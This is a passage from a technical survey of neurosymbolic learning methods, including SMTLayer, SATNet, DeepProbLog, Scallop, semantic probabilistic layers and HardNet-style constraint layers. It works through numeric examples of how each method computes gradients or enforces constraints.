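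Digit addition violates the second condition for every sum except 0 and 18, which account for two of the hundred ordered pairs of digits. Even 18 satisfies it only if the rules limit each digit to 9. The formula Wang and colleagues print, a + b = y, has no such limit, so with four bits per digit, the readings 3 and 15 would also add up to 18. The other tasks have similar problems. Many different equations have the same x, as Fredrikson and colleagues note, and the puzzle about the suspects has only three possible answers.

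When several assignments satisfy the constraint, training can reinforce mistakes. Suppose the images show 3 and 6 but the network reads 4 and 5. The sum is still 9, so the layer finds no conflict and makes the network more confident in both misreadings.

The third condition also fits the experiments poorly, because it suits simple models, such as linear ones, and not networks with many layers. The theorem also doesn't cover the core method, which the main experiments used. Wang and colleagues explain that many cores may exist and that only the readings in the chosen core receive a correction, so the gradients differ from those of labelled symbols. They suspect the core method behaves more like block coordinate descent, which adjusts a few variables at a time while holding the others fixed, but they leave the analysis to future work.

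The evidence for SMTLayer is therefore its test results, such as 98.1% accuracy on all digit pairs after training only on pairs of equal digits. One likely reason is that the same network classifies every image. Two 3s labeled only with their sum, 6, could also be a 2 and a 4, but a network that classifies all 3s alike can only get a sum of 6 by classifying each as 3.

In abductive learning, a reasoner revises the network's symbols to fit the known answer, and the network then trains on the revised symbols. Gao and Jiang (2026) showed in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* that this training can go wrong even when the data as a whole allow only the true symbols. They considered two classes of images, worth 0 and 1, and labelled pairs of images with their sums. A pair from the same class sums to 0 or 2, which determines both symbols, but a mixed pair sums to 1, which also fits if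 the network has the two classes reversed.

The reasoner revises each pair separately, so if a network's initial predictions lean towards the reversed reading, every mixed pair reinforces it. In tests with photos of birds and cats, all 96 training runs learned the right symbols when mixed pairs had 90% of the weight in the loss. At 98%, 25 of the 96 runs ended with every training image in the wrong class. These runs trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network, and they averaged over all the revisions that fit instead of choosing one. SMTLayer also corrects each example separately, so it could fail in the same way.

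### Training signals from logic without a solver

*Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) avoids solver calls by turning the rules into a loss. Its method, CL-STE, rounds the network's probabilities to 0 or 1 in the forward pass. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses 1 instead, which lets the gradient through unchanged. This straight-through estimator comes from work on networks whose parameters are all binary.

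One of their examples has two rules: if a is true then b is true, and if a and b are both true then c is true. The data say that a is true. The network gives b a probability of 0.1 and c a probability of 0.9, which round to 0 and 1, so the first rule is broken. The loss has three parts:

- The first part makes direct deductions. Since a is true, b must be true, which gives b a gradient of −1.
- The second part penalises broken rules and gives b another −½.
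- The third part favours the current values in rules that already hold. It gives b a gradient of +½ and c a gradient of −½.

The total gradient is −1 for b and −½ for c, so training raises both probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever a direct deduction is available, it determines the sign of the total gradient.

Each rule contributes to the gradient independently, which lets a GPU process many rules and examples at once. But the loss doesn't reflect what the rules imply in combination. If the network reads 3 and 5 when the sum is 9, for example, the penalty for the broken rule pushes equally towards all ten pairs that make 9. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic solvers may give better gradients.

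CL-STE is much faster than two other systems. It took 22 seconds for one pass through 30,000 digit-addition examples, compared with 292 for NeurASP, another neurosymbolic system, and 2,565 for DeepProbLog. It classified 97.5% of single digits correctly, slightly fewer than the other two (97.9% and 98.4%). For sums of three-digit numbers, it took 402 seconds, while the others did not finish within 24 hours. Yang and colleagues published these results before SMTLayer existed, so the results don't directly compare CL-STE with SMTLayer.

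The rounding step can make training unstable. In one task, the network had to learn to read digits from labels that indicated only whether a certain digit appeared among five images. Accuracy averaged 51.1% and varied widely between runs when CL-STE rounded the raw outputs, but reached 95.0% when it first converted them to probabilities. The rules must also be written as simple clauses. Digit addition takes 19 clauses over 119 true-or-false variables, while an SMT solver needs only a + b = y. Like any penalty in the loss, CL-STE does not guarantee that later outputs will follow the rules.

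*TurboSAT* (2025) uses the straight-through trick for a different purpose, to search for solutions to SAT problems on a GPU.

### Later ways to train with a solver

*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) also uses a reasoning program to correct the symbols and then trains the network on the corrections. It calculates how probable each assignment of symbols is, given the label and the network's current predictions. With a sum of 9, the network would train on all ten pairs, weighted by probability. Seibt and colleagues prove that when the calculation is exact, this gives the same gradient as differentiating through the reasoning. The method also works with approximate reasoning programs that have no usable derivative.

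Seibt and colleagues also tested a version that keeps only the most probable assignment, much as SMTLayer does with MaxSMT. The two can choose different assignments, because the softmax in SMTLayer gives more relative weight to confident readings. On sums of two four-digit numbers, the single-assignment version averaged 33.4% accuracy and varied widely between runs, while the weighted mixture reached 92.5%. They attribute the failures to poor local optima. This suggests that committing to one correction early can reduce accuracy, at least on sums much longer than those in the SMTLayer experiments.

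Choosing a target close to the network's current prediction can also help. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) trained networks to solve logical formulas directly. Many formulas have several solutions, so they used the one closest to the network's prediction as the training target. Finding that solution is a MaxSAT problem. They report that this significantly improved performance on problems with many solutions.

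Researchers have also trained language models with rewards based on solver output. *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) uses tools such as compilers and solvers to identify which parts of a model's output are wrong, and gives each part its own reward, much as SMTLayer gives each reading its own gradient. For a small model trained to write C++ code, this improved functional correctness by 31.43% over ordinary fine-tuning. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains language models to translate logic problems into calls to solvers such as Z3, which SMTLayer also uses. It rewards correct answers and also gives a small reward of 0.1 when the final call runs without errors and uses the assigned solver.

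Unsatisfiable cores can also guide corrections without changing a model's parameters. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a language model translates a problem into formal rules for a solver. If the rules contradict one another, the system gives the model a minimal core to use in revising its translation, and repeats this up to a set number of times.

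## How do relaxed and probabilistic reasoning layers work?

Relaxed and probabilistic layers accept values between true and false. A small change in the network's outputs therefore causes a small change in the answer, and the layer has an ordinary gradient. SMTLayer needs a substitute for the gradient because it rounds every network output to true or false before the solver runs.

### SATNet: truth values as directions

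*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) builds a layer around MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A clause such as "a or not b" is true if at least one of its parts is true. The layer solves a relaxation of MaxSAT, which replaces the discrete problem with a smooth one.

The relaxation replaces each truth value with a unit vector, an arrow of length 1. One fixed vector, v⊤, stands for truth. A variable is true if its vector points the same way as v⊤ and false if it points the opposite way, and the directions in between express uncertainty. A matrix S holds the clauses, one per row. In an ordinary MaxSAT problem, the entry for a variable is 1 if the clause contains it, −1 if the clause contains its negation, and 0 otherwise. The entry for v⊤ is always −1. (A scaling factor for each clause is left out here.) The layer then solves:

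minimise ⟨SᵀS, VᵀV⟩, subject to ‖vᵢ‖ = 1 for every i

The columns of V are the vectors. For each clause, the layer sums the vectors, weighted by that clause's row of S, and squares the length of the result. The objective is the total of these squares over all clauses. For "a or b", the weighted sum is vₐ + v_b − v⊤. If both variables are false, this equals −3v⊤, which adds 9 to the objective. The other three assignments each add 1, so minimising the objective steers the layer away from the assignment that breaks the clause.

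This problem is equivalent to a semidefinite programme, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix, as long as the vectors have more than √(2n) dimensions for n variables. SATNet solves it by coordinate descent, which adjusts one vector at a time and holds the others fixed:

gᵢ = Σ (sⱼᵀsᵢ) vⱼ, summed over all j except i

vᵢ = −gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖

Here sᵢ is the column of S that belongs to variable i. Suppose the input fixes a as false, so that vₐ = −v⊤. For the clause "a or b", g_b is vₐ − v⊤ = −2v⊤, and the update sets v_b to v⊤, which makes b true. If a is true, the two terms cancel and the clause does not affect b.

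The forward pass has three steps:

1. Turn each input probability z into a vector at an angle of π(1 − z) from v⊤.
2. Give the unknown variables random directions, then repeat the update on them until they settle. The input vectors stay fixed.
3. Turn each unknown vector back into a probability, 1 − θ/π, where θ is its angle from v⊤. An angle of 60 degrees, for example, gives 2/3.

The backward pass uses implicit differentiation, as OptNet does. The condition it differentiates is that another update would leave every vector where it is. The layer first converts the incoming gradient into a gradient dₒ for each output vector. It then finds a correction uₒ for each output, again by coordinate descent:

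uₒ = Pₒ(dₒ − Σ (sⱼᵀsₒ) uⱼ) / ‖gₒ‖, summed over the other outputs j

The matrix Pₒ = I − vₒvₒᵀ removes the component along vₒ, because a unit vector can change only its direction. The gradient for an input vector vᵢ is −Σ (sₒᵀsᵢ)uₒ, summed over the outputs. The gradient for the clause matrix is −S(UᵀV + VᵀU), where U has the corrections uₒ in its output columns and zeros in the rest. In both the forward and backward passes, each round of updates takes time proportional to the product of the number of variables, the number of clauses and the dimension of the vectors.

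SATNet learns the rules through the gradient for S, so nobody has to write the clauses. S starts from arbitrary weights, and the designer chooses only how many rows it has and how many spare variables to add. For Sudoku, Wang, Donti and colleagues used 600 rows and 300 spare variables. The learned entries can be any real numbers, so a person can't simply read the rules of Sudoku off the rows.

One test scrambled the bits of every puzzle in the same way, which destroys the layout of the board but keeps the logical relations. SATNet still solved 98.3% of new puzzles, while the better of two convolutional networks fell from 15.1% to 0%. This is expected, because SATNet receives the board as a plain list of bits and never uses the layout. The test confirms that SATNet learned relations between bits, but SATNet does not guarantee that a given answer satisfies the rules, because the learned matrix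 may be wrong and the relaxation is only approximate. SATNet also fails on pictures of puzzles when the training data contain no labels for the digits shown.

### DeepProbLog: adding up the possible readings

DeepProbLog keeps the programmer's rules exact and applies them to every possible assignment of symbols to the images. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that entail it.

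Suppose the label of two images is 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Two assignments produce the right sum:

P(sum = 1) = p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The gradient of this probability with respect to p₁(0) is p₂(1), or 0.8. With respect to p₁(1), it is p₂(0), or 0.2.

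The software computes these numbers without listing the assignments one by one. As *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* explains, the software first discards everything irrelevant to the question, such as the digits 2 to 9 when the sum is 1. It writes the rest as a logical formula and compiles it into an arithmetic circuit, a graph in which "and" becomes multiplication and "or" becomes addition. Each node holds a value and its gradient. In the example, the node for "0 and 1" holds 0.72 with gradients (0.8, 0) for p₁(0) and p₁(1), and the node for "1 and 0" holds 0.02 with (0, 0.2). Adding the two nodes gives 0.74 with (0.8, 0.2). Backpropagation then continues into the network as usual.

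The compilation step is needed because the probability of "A or B" is not always the sum of their probabilities. Manhaeve and colleagues use the example of an alarm that goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (probability 0.2). Adding the two gives 0.3, which counts the case of both events twice. The compiled circuit instead adds two cases that can't overlap, an earthquake (0.2) and a burglary without an earthquake (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), to get 0.28.

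The rules can also contain learnable probabilities. In another example from the longer paper, some of the training sums are random, and the program learns to estimate what share of them are random while it learns to read the digits.

Training minimises −log P. Both gradients in the example are positive, but the softmax makes the probabilities for the first image add up to 1, so one reading can become more probable only if the other becomes less so. Given that the two digits sum to 1, the current predictions imply that the first digit is a 0 with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. Training therefore moves p₁(0) from 0.9 towards 0.97 and p₁(1) from 0.1 towards 0.03. After one gradient step of size 1 on the network's scores, p₁(0) is 0.91, p₂(1) is 0.85 and the probability of the label is 0.79. The step takes the favoured pair from 36 times as probable as the other to about 59 times.

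If the images show a 1 and then a 0, this step increases the error even though it lowers the loss. Only other training examples can correct the error, such as two 0s labeled with the sum 0.

Which digit is favoured depends on the probability of the whole pair, not of the single digit. With p₁(0) = 0.6 and p₂(0) = 0.7, both images look more like 0s, but the label rules out two 0s. "1 and 0" has a probability of 0.28 and "0 and 1" has a probability of 0.18, so p₁(0) falls towards 0.39.

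A related result applies to networks that give one probability to each complete assignment. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) restates it as the winner-take-all theorem: of two acceptable assignments, the one that starts out more probable increases its lead with every training step. Zombori and colleagues proved this only for a single linear layer followed by a softmax, but experiments show the same effect in deeper networks.

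### Scallop: keeping the likeliest proofs

The sum in DeepProbLog takes a lot of computation when many assignments lead to the same answer. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a language that shortens this sum. Scallop's programs consist of if-then rules, and each conclusion carries a list of its proofs. A proof is a set of input facts that is enough to derive the conclusion, such as "the first digit is 0 and the second is 1". As it combines facts, Scallop keeps only the k most probable proofs. It then computes the exact probability that at least one of them holds.

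With k = 1, Scallop keeps the proof with probability 0.72 in the example and drops the one with probability 0.02. The result, 0.72, is close to the exact 0.74, but the gradients for p₁(1) and p₂(0) become zero. Scallop also has a method that needs less computation because it tracks no proofs. It takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", so only one input receives a gradient.

| Method | Value for a sum of 1 | Gradient for p₁(0) | p₁(1) | p₂(0) | p₂(1) |
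|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Best proof only (k = 1) | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lost gradients matter more than the lost 0.02. Training with all proofs moves p₁(0) towards 0.97, whereas training with k = 1 moves it towards 1, as if the most likely pair were a label. Seibt and colleagues' single-assignment version, which did badly on long sums, also treats one assignment as if it were a label. In this example k = 2 restores the exact result, but a sum of 9 would require k = 10.

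A small k works for many tasks. Li and colleagues say k = 3 is usually a good choice. They used k = 1 for a maze game in which a network identifies what is in each cell and the rules are used to find a path that avoids enemies. After 50 training games, the program reached the goal in 99.4% of test games. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* that k had little or no effect on Scallop's robustness in many tasks.

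### Semantic probabilistic layers: removing forbidden outputs

DeepProbLog and Scallop use rules to derive an answer from symbols. A semantic probabilistic layer applies rules to the outputs themselves. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed it to replace the last layer of a network that predicts many related labels at once. It computes:

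p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is a probability distribution that the network sets, and c is 1 if the output y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Z(x) is the sum of q × c over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

For example, a traffic light's red and green lamps must never be on together. The network gives red a probability of 0.5 and green 0.4, and the two are independent under q.

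| Output | q | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lamp | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Red only | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Green only | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Both lamps | 0.2 | 0 |

The layer sets the last row to zero and divides the others by Z = 0.8, so the forbidden output has zero probability however the network is trained.

With hundreds of labels, no computer could list every row of such a table, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the constraint into a circuit. Consider the rules that every cat is an animal and every dog is an animal. Five of the eight combinations of the three labels obey them, but the circuit needs only two branches. Either "animal" is true and the other labels are free, or all three are false. If the network gives the labels independent probabilities a, c and d for animal, cat and dog, then:

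Z = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − d)

More generally, q can be a circuit too, which lets it represent correlations between labels. If the two circuits split up the variables in compatible ways, the layer computes the probability of an output in time proportional to the product of their sizes. Finding the most probable output exactly also requires that the branches never overlap. When q's branches do overlap, Ahmed and colleagues use an approximation.

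One test of the layer used the Warcraft maps with 12 by 12 tiles. The constraint required the output to be a connected path between the two corners but did not require it to be the cheapest path, so the network still had to learn the costs from examples.

| Last layer or training method | Exact path | Valid path | Tiles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 55.0% | 56.9% | 97.7% |
| Independent labels with a penalty | 59.4% | 61.2% | 97.7% |
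| Semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2% | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The layer got slightly fewer individual tiles right because a valid path that takes a different route from the label can differ from it on many tiles. A path with one missing tile is broken but still scores well on individual tiles. Vlastelica and colleagues' results on these maps aren't comparable, because they count any lowest-cost route as correct and use a solver to compute the route.

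Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with an earlier method that also guarantees valid outputs, using 12 datasets in which labels form a hierarchy. On 11 of them, the layer predicted every label correctly significantly more often, for example 58.7% of the time against 48.2% on images of microalgae. Since both methods always obeyed the hierarchy, the difference probably comes from the layer's ability to represent correlations.

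### What the independence assumption rules out

In the digit example, multiplying p₁(0) by p₂(1) assumes that the two readings are independent given the images. According to *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), the vast majority of systems that predict symbols and then reason about them make this assumption. They assume independence because it requires far fewer probabilities. For 20 true-or-false symbols, an independent model needs 20 probabilities, while a model of every combination needs about a million.

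A model that treats its outputs as independent can't represent some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one image shows a 0 and another shows a 1, but the network can't tell which is which and the label gives only their sum, 1. The network should give each order a probability of 0.5. But if it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each image, each of the four possible pairs gets 0.25, so the correct sum gets only 0.5. The model can give the correct sum a probability of 1 only by picking one order with certainty.

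van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved a general version of this. They start from the traffic light, where the loss for the rule is:

−log(1 − p(red) × p(green))

The loss reaches zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero, so a network that minimises it must treat one particular lamp as certainly off, even though the rule does not favour either lamp. In general, an independent model minimises such a loss exactly when it fixes some symbols with certainty and those values alone guarantee the constraint. For digit addition, each minimum is a single pair of digits, and no chain of equally good distributions connects one pair to another. This helps explain why training can get stuck on a wrong reading. However, the theorem applies to the space of probabilities, not to the network's parameters.

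Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires dispute that independence is the cause. They built traffic lights out of handwritten digits, with a 1 for a lit lamp and a 0 for an unlit one, and trained networks on both allowed and forbidden combinations. Independent networks showed no bias towards an arbitrary answer, but a single network with one output per combination did. One of its outputs received most of the probability whichever allowed combination the network was shown. They argue that the earlier result came from a loss that used only allowed examples.

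Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) with a task whose labels fit two readings of the images. The network receives two images, each a 0 or a 1, and the label indicates only whether they differ, so swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves every label unchanged. All 20 of their independent models learned to predict the labels, but 11 confidently read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

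The two experiments are compatible. In the traffic-light task, swapping the digits would turn two dark lamps into two lit ones and contradict the label, so the data determine the right reading and an independent model can represent it. Independence is harmful when the data allow more than one reading, because the model then can't represent uncertainty about which is right.

Dropping the assumption is not enough to fix this. Van Krieken and colleagues also trained a network with one output for each of the four pairs. It learned to give each consistent pair a probability of 0.5, but only when the loss explicitly rewarded spreading probability over all consistent pairs. With the usual loss, such networks also tend to favour one consistent pair arbitrarily, as the winner-take-all theorem predicts.

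Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that independence is a modelling choice. For example, a DeepProbLog program can make two symbols depend on a shared cause. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but point out that the fixed programs in common benchmarks don't do this. Semantic probabilistic layers create dependence by removing forbidden outputs. In the traffic-light table, red and green can each occur, but never together, which no independent model can represent.

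### The cost of counting

DeepProbLog's sum is a weighted model count, the total weight of all assignments that make a formula true. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Counting has to account for every solution, whereas a SAT solver can stop at the first. Two four-digit numbers, for example, have 100 million possible readings.

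Compiling the formula into a circuit does much of this work in advance. The same circuit can be reused for any images with the same label, and evaluating it takes time proportional to its size. But in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so compilation can run out of time or memory.

Some recent software speeds up the calculation by running it on a GPU, without changing the result. *Lobster* (2025) does this for Scallop-style programs. Training was 1.2 to 16 times faster than with Scallop, which runs its logic on the CPU. The neural network ran on a GPU in both cases, so the gain depends on how much of the training time goes into logic. Marra and colleagues describe KLay (2025), which rearranges compiled circuits so that a GPU can evaluate many nodes at once. But a GPU doesn't make the circuit any smaller or easier to compile.

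DPNL (2026) searches through the assignments instead of building the whole circuit, and it skips any group whose answer is already settled. An approximate version stops early and returns proven bounds on the probability. In the digit example, a search that has covered only the cases where the first digit is 0 has found a total probability of 0.72 for cases where the sum is 1 and 0.18 for cases where it is not. The remaining 0.1 has not been searched, so the probability of a sum of 1 must lie between 0.72 and 0.82. The search is still slow on problems where few groups can be settled early.

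Other methods avoid the full count during training. One replaces it with many small calculations, each predicting one symbol from the others. It uses an exact solver only when the trained system makes a prediction. Marra and colleagues report that this allows training on protein designs with several thousand interacting amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

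## How can every output be made to satisfy a constraint?

The semantic probabilistic layer works on true-or-false labels. Many outputs are instead numbers, such as a robot's speed or the share of a portfolio in each stock. Layers that constrain these numbers mostly have to handle inequalities.

A network can satisfy a constraint and still be useless. For example, if the output must stay below 1, a network that always outputs 0 satisfies the constraint. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) therefore asks for a second guarantee. Ordinary networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. A network with an enforcement layer should still be able to approximate every function that obeys the constraint. This guarantee covers only which functions the network can represent, so training may still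 produce a poor one.

### Linear inequalities

HardNet handles affine constraints, which have the form bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ. Here y is the list of outputs, each row of the matrix A belongs to one constraint, and bˡ and bᵘ are the lower and upper bounds. All three can depend on the input, so a robot's permitted speeds can shrink as it approaches an obstacle. From the network's raw output f, the layer computes:

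y = f + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − Af) − ReLU(Af − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the bracket contains the size of each violation and a zero for each constraint that already holds. The pseudoinverse A⁺ turns these violations into a change in the outputs. Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, this change brings each violated constraint exactly to its bound and leaves the value of every other constraint unchanged.

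In the earlier projection example, where the raw output is (0.8, 0.7) and the only constraint is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, HardNet also returns (0.55, 0.45). With a second constraint, z₁ ≤ 0.9, which the raw output already satisfies, HardNet keeps z₁ at 0.8 and returns (0.8, 0.2), although (0.55, 0.45) is still allowed and is closer to the raw output. The advantage is that the layer uses a formula instead of a solver.

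The formula requires A to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. A can therefore have no more rows than there are outputs. Adding z₂ ≤ 0.9 to the example breaks this condition, because the layer would have to lower the sum while keeping both numbers fixed. AAᵀ then has no inverse. A more general pseudoinverse still exists, but it gives a compromise of about (0.63, 0.53), which adds up to 1.17.

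Min and Azizan prove that HardNet can approximate any function that satisfies the constraint, provided the rank condition holds. The correction increases the distance to such a function by at most a constant factor, so if the network's uncorrected output is close to the function, the corrected output is too.

In one test of HardNet, networks trained on 50 points of a curve, with inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, were tested on inputs between −2 and 2. HardNet's layer had limits on the curve for the whole test range. Its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one with a penalty in the loss. Much of the gain probably comes from inputs outside the training range, where the limits provide information that the training points don't.

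Another test trained networks to steer a vehicle around two obstacles, with safety constraints stricter than just not hitting them. HardNet had an average cost of 519 and no violations. The network trained with a penalty had a lower cost of 480 but violated the constraints. A conventional safe controller, which changes a preset controller as little as possible, had a cost of 948.

### More constraints than outputs

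CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, removes the rank condition by trying many small sets of constraints. For each set γ, it calculates a candidate that satisfies those constraints with exact equality:

y = f − A_γ⁺(A_γ f − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w

The first two terms give the nearest point where the chosen constraints all hold with equality. The last term moves the candidate along the boundary by an amount that depends on w, the output of a second trained network. CAffNet discards every candidate that breaks any constraint and returns the remaining one closest to f. If f already satisfies every constraint, CAffNet returns it unchanged.

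With the three constraints in the example, the result is (0.55, 0.45) when w = (0, 0) and (0.65, 0.35) when w = (0.2, 0). Both points are on the boundary, so training can move the result along the boundary to the point that best serves the task.

Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate satisfies all the constraints whenever an allowed point exists. They also prove that CAffNet can approximate every permitted function. The difficulty is that there can be many sets of constraints. An equality counts as two inequalities, so five inequalities and three equalities on five outputs already produce 1,023 sets. A lighter version uses only the sets that contain a single constraint and the largest sets.

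The table shows a test of this size, in which networks learned to imitate an optimisation solver on 1,000 test problems. IPOPT is a conventional solver, and a lower objective is better.

| Method | Objective | Equalities broken | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −0.349 | 0% | 25.7 s |
| Network with a penalty | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
| HardNet with a penalty | −0.318 | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
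| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 1.3 s |
| CAffNet, lighter version | −0.343 | 0% | 0.7 s |

HardNet fails here because Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave the problem more constraints than outputs. The objective varied by about 0.5 between runs even for IPOPT, so the constraint violations are a more reliable comparison than the objective values.

In a robot navigation test, CAffNet obeyed every constraint, while the other two networks each broke 2.6% of them and collided with obstacles. However, CAffNet's cost was about twice theirs. When a network was trained without the layer and the projection was added afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. CAffNet can also produce sudden jumps in the commands, because a small change in the input can change which candidate is closest.

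### Curved constraints

For convex constraints that aren't affine, Min and Azizan suggest using a differentiable solver such as CVXPYlayers to find the nearest allowed point. They prove that this version can also approximate every permitted function. If the constraints aren't convex, finding the nearest point can be hard.

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace the single correction with many small ones. At the current point, the layer approximates each constraint by a straight line or plane, takes a step towards satisfying the approximation, and repeats:

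yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(yₖ)

The matrix J contains the slopes of the constraints at yₖ, and r lists the violations. Without ε, this is HardNet's formula applied to the approximation. Steps without ε keep the approximate values of all satisfied constraints fixed, which can stop the point from ever reaching the allowed region when the boundaries are curved. A positive ε relaxes this restriction and ensures that the matrix in the formula can be inverted, however many constraints there are.

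Suppose the raw output is again (0.8, 0.7), but the constraint is now z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1, a circle. The left-hand side is 1.13, so the violation is 0.13. With ε = 0.3, the first step leads to (0.757, 0.662), where the violation is 0.011. The second step reduces the violation to about 0.0008.

The convergence theorem uses V, which is half the sum of the squared violations. It has three conditions:

- The gradient of V changes at a rate of at most L.
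- Wherever a violation remains, V is steep enough: ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV for some positive μ.
- The constraint functions change at a rate of at most G.

If an allowed point exists and ε is greater than L/2, every step then reduces V by at least a fixed percentage. The steepness condition can fail for an ordinary obstacle. For example, if the only constraint is to stay outside a circle, the slope is zero at the circle's centre, so a point there never moves.

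The theorem guarantees that enough steps will bring violations below any chosen tolerance, but not to exactly zero. It may also require more damping than is useful. In the circle example, L is about 4.8, so the theorem applies only if ε is above 2.4, yet the steps converge quickly with ε = 0.3. The paper's experiment also used 0.3, although its equations of motion make L at least 2, which would require ε above 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that experiment, and the evidence for small violations comes from its measurements.

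In that experiment, a network planned a vehicle's next ten steps around an obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. With HardNet++ making 500 corrections per plan, the average objective value over 100 starting positions was 1.4% above the optimum, compared with 24.8% for a penalty and 13.6% for DC3, an older method that reduces violations by gradient steps. The largest violation of the equations of motion was 0.058 with HardNet++ and zero with DC3, which solves these equations directly. The largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006 with HardNet++ and 0.066 with DC3. Goertzen and colleagues do not prove that a network with this layer can approximate every permitted function.

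### Keeping the gradient at the boundary

Projections can lose gradients at the boundary. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this by never placing an output there. Their layer requires a convex allowed region and an anchor point u₀ strictly inside it. It maps each raw output u to:

p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²)(q(u) − u₀)

If u is allowed, q(u) is u. Otherwise, q(u) is the point where the line from the anchor to u leaves the region. The factor r rises smoothly with distance from the anchor and approaches 1 without reaching it, so the result is always strictly inside the region.

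In the example with z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, suppose the anchor is (0, 0) and r(ρ) = 0.1 + 0.9ρ/(ρ + 1), one of the forms they suggest. The raw output (0.8, 0.7) has q = (0.53, 0.47) and r = 0.58, which give a final output of (0.31, 0.27). An incoming gradient of (1, 1), which the ordinary projection turned into zero, now becomes about (0.32, 0.28), so training can lower both numbers in the output.

Different raw outputs always give different results, and Schneider and Kuhn prove that wherever the derivative exists, it never completely blocks a direction. They also prove that the network can approximate every continuous function with values in the allowed region, even one whose values reach the boundary.

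The layer has two drawbacks. It changes even outputs that were already allowed, turning (0.3, 0.2) into (0.06, 0.04), so it is unsuitable for repairing a trained network. And when the best answer is on the boundary, the raw output has to grow without limit to approach it. At a distance of 10 from the anchor, the result in this example is within 1% of the boundary, but the length of the returned gradient has fallen from 0.42 to about 0.002.

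One experiment trained networks to divide money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. Soft-Radial Projection reached a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for the ordinary projection. RAYEN moves outputs along the same lines as Soft-Radial Projection but stops at the boundary. In a second experiment, which distributed taxis among 150 zones, Soft-Radial Projection and RAYEN both served 84% of demand, while the ordinary projection served 72%. RAYEN also blocks some gradients, so blocking them does not always harm the result.

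### Either-or constraints

Many constraints allow alternatives, such as a machine being either off or above a minimum speed. The allowed values then form separate regions, so none of the convex methods above applies to the whole set.

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, write such a rule as a list of cases joined by "or" and give the network a separate output formula for each case. For the rule "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2", the two formulas are:

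h₁ = g(x̃) + 2

h₂ = −g(−x̃) − 2

Here x̃ is the raw output and g is a smooth function that is always positive. A raw output of 1 becomes about 3.3 in the first case and −2.3 in the second, so the rule holds whichever case the network selects. During training, the network learns a probability q(k) for each case k by minimising:

−Σ q(k)[log p(hₖ | k) + log p(k) − log q(k)]

The first term rewards cases whose formula fits the data. The other two penalize probabilities that are far from their starting values, p(k).

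The guarantee is exact, but the list of cases can become very long. If each of 20 machines must be either off or above a minimum speed, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Hoernle and colleagues do not prove which functions the network can approximate.

One experiment tested MultiplexNet on CIFAR100, a collection of photos in 100 classes that form 20 groups, such as trees. The constraint required the network to put most of its probability on a single group. MultiplexNet always satisfied it, while a plain network did so 83.8% of the time. MultiplexNet chose the right group for 85.4% of the images, compared with 84.0% for the plain network, and the right class for 74.4%, compared with 75.0%. It therefore satisfied the constraint but chose the wrong group for about one image in seven.

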